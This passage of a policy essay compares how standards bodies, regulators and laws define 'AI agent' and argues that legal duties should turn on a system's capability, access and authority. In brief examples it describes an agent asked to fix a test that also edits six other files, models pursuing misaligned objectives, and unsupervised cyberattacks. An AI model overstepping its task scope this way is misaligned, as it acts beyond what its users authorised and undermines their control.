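The fixed chain should fail the *AI Agent Index*'s criteria, since its LLM chooses no tools. But 13 of the 30 indexed systems are business platforms that typically let customers build workflows with "agentic actions" at particular steps. Staufer and colleagues recorded the most capable version a customer could easily set up. A customer who built only a fixed sequence on one of these platforms could still truthfully say that it came from a product in the Index.

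*Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (2022), an ISO/IEC international standard that predates ChatGPT, defines an AI agent as an automated entity that senses its environment, responds to it and acts "to achieve its goals". "Automated" means only that the entity works without human intervention under specified conditions. The fixed chain arguably qualifies because it reads a test result and edits a program without human help. The definition, read literally, also covers a thermostat.

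The standard reserves "autonomous" for a system that can change its own goal or intended field of use without outside control. Few commercial agents are meant to do that, so most products that vendors call autonomous agents would count as agents but not as autonomous. The standard also defines an AI system as working towards "human-defined objectives", but its definition of an AI agent refers to "its goals" without specifying where those come from. However, ISO/IEC states in the introduction that it doesn't intend to anthropomorphize AI. Other bodies now apply the definition of an agent to LLMs. For example, *Agentic AI*, from the connected-device standards body oneM2M, quotes it at the start of a discussion of systems built on foundation models.

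The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) defines agents by their parts. Its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) says an AI agent system consists of at least one generative model and scaffolding software that gives the model tools for "a range of discretionary actions". The request covers only systems that can make persistent changes outside themselves, and excludes chatbots and retrieval systems that aren't set up to act autonomously. The coding agent clearly counts. The fixed chain probably doesn't, because although it makes lasting edits, its LLM has no tools and no discretion over what happens next.

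NIST handles goals better than most sources by listing models that "pursue misaligned objectives" among the risks on which it requests comment. Readers therefore can't infer that a system has such objectives because it is an agent, or that it is not an agent because it lacks them. However, when the American National Standards Institute (ANSI) publicised the request, its *Mitigating Risks of AI Agent Systems* (2026) made goals part of the definition, explaining that agents perceive their environment, make decisions and act "to achieve specific goals". NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* uses a third sense, delegation, when it calls for agents that function securely "on behalf of users".

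The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, regulates "AI systems" and doesn't define "AI agent". An AI system must infer from its input how to generate outputs, for "explicit or implicit objectives", and may have varying levels of autonomy. The fixed chain and the coding agent both qualify because they contain an LLM. The European Commission explained in guidelines of February 2025 that a system's objectives are internal to it and may differ from the purpose its provider intends. The Commission was referring to the goals of the tasks the system performs, but a decision theorist could easily read this as a claim about what the system wants.

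| Source | Main condition | Fixed workflow | Coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report*, 2025 edition | Plans, adapts and acts with little oversight | No | Yes, if left alone |
| Staufer and colleagues | Chooses tools, can change things, makes three or more tool calls | No, though its platform may be listed | Meets the agency criteria; listed only if public and general |
| ISO/IEC | Automated; senses and acts to achieve its goals | Arguably | Yes |
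| NIST | Generative model with tools for discretionary actions | Probably not | Yes |
| EU AI Act | No definition of "agent"; covers AI systems | Covered as an AI system | Covered as an AI system |
| US electronic transactions law | "Electronic agent": acts without review by an individual | Yes, if nobody reviews it | Yes, if nobody reviews it |

Statutory definitions of software agents are hard to find outside the older contract laws, which use the term "electronic agent". The Mississippi Legislature's *House Bill 1723* (2026), in the version sent to the governor, defines "artificial intelligence" by its human-defined objectives and outputs, and would cover both programs. *What is agent compliance*, from the trade site Forkast, says that no country has passed a comprehensive statute on AI agents, though a narrower law may still define them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The State of State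 AI* (2025) lists uncertain definitions and agentic AI as two separate issues facing US states.

Legislators can sometimes avoid the problem by naming both chatbots and agents in a bill. Steptoe's *State AI Legislative Tracker* (2026) includes a failed Illinois bill about consumers who might mistake "a chatbot or AI agent" for a human representative. A company could not have escaped that bill by arguing about which one it used.

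### Should the law define "agent"?

One approach is to avoid the word "agent" and ask what a system can do, what it can access and what its user has authorised. Suppose a company has a fixed workflow in which an LLM extracts the amounts from 500 invoices a night and code pays them. If the LLM gets 2% of the amounts wrong, the company makes ten wrong payments a night. Another company lets an LLM search its records in a loop and choose when to stop, but gives it no way to pay anyone. A rule that applied only to systems whose LLM chooses the next step would cover the second system but not the first.

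Such a rule would also be easy to evade. If the law adopted the threshold of three tool calls, a vendor could combine three operations in one tool. If it exempted systems that require human approval, the vendor could add a button that customers learn to press without looking. It would be harder to hide the software's ability to move money, because the software would not be worth buying without it.

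Lawmakers have already written rules of this kind. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, separates a model's capabilities from its propensities and from its affordances, such as access to tools. A developer can therefore report that a model has dangerous access without deciding whether it has goals. California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, counts a cyberattack that a model carries out without meaningful human oversight as a possible source of catastrophic risk. Another California law, AB 316, prevents defendants from arguing that an AI caused the harm autonomously. This removes much of the legal incentive to make the first faulty inference, since a company cannot defend itself in court by claiming that its product had a will of its own.

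The main argument for one legal definition is predictability. A small company can find out fairly cheaply whether an LLM in its product chooses among tools. Measuring the product's capabilities takes expert testing, and the results may change with the next model. A definition based on access alone would be too broad, because it would cover millions of ordinary scripts that can delete files and create more paperwork than regulators could handle. What a system is authorized to do is often unclear until something goes wrong, for example if a developer asks it to repair a test and it also changes six other files.

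A common definition would also help people compare records. If one company reports the Hugging Face incident as involving two models and another reports a similar one as involving 700 agents, a regulator will learn very little from adding up the reports. Some legal duties also require a definition. Staufer and colleagues found that most of the indexed agents do not by default disclose to users or third parties that they are AI. A law requiring this disclosure would have to specify which products it covered.

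These arguments support defining the term, but not limiting it to one definition. Tax law and labour law can define "employee" differently because they have different purposes, and most people manage with both definitions. A disclosure law should cover anything that a member of the public could mistake for a person, including a chatbot without tools. A security rule should cover anything that can make lasting changes outside itself, including a workflow that pays invoices. It is probably enough for incident reports to include the number of running instances and the models they ran on. A single definition wide enough for all these purposes would cover nearly all software, and any narrower definition would leave out something that one of the laws should cover.

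Duties meant to prevent harm seem better based on a system's capability, access and authority than on whether it counts as an "agent". A threshold, such as the value of the payments a system can make, would exclude ordinary scripts. Where a statute needs the word "agent", its drafters could follow NIST and define it by criteria an inspector can check. If they required a system to have "goals of its own", a regulator would have to win an unsettled scientific argument before enforcing the law against a company whose software had emptied a customer's account.
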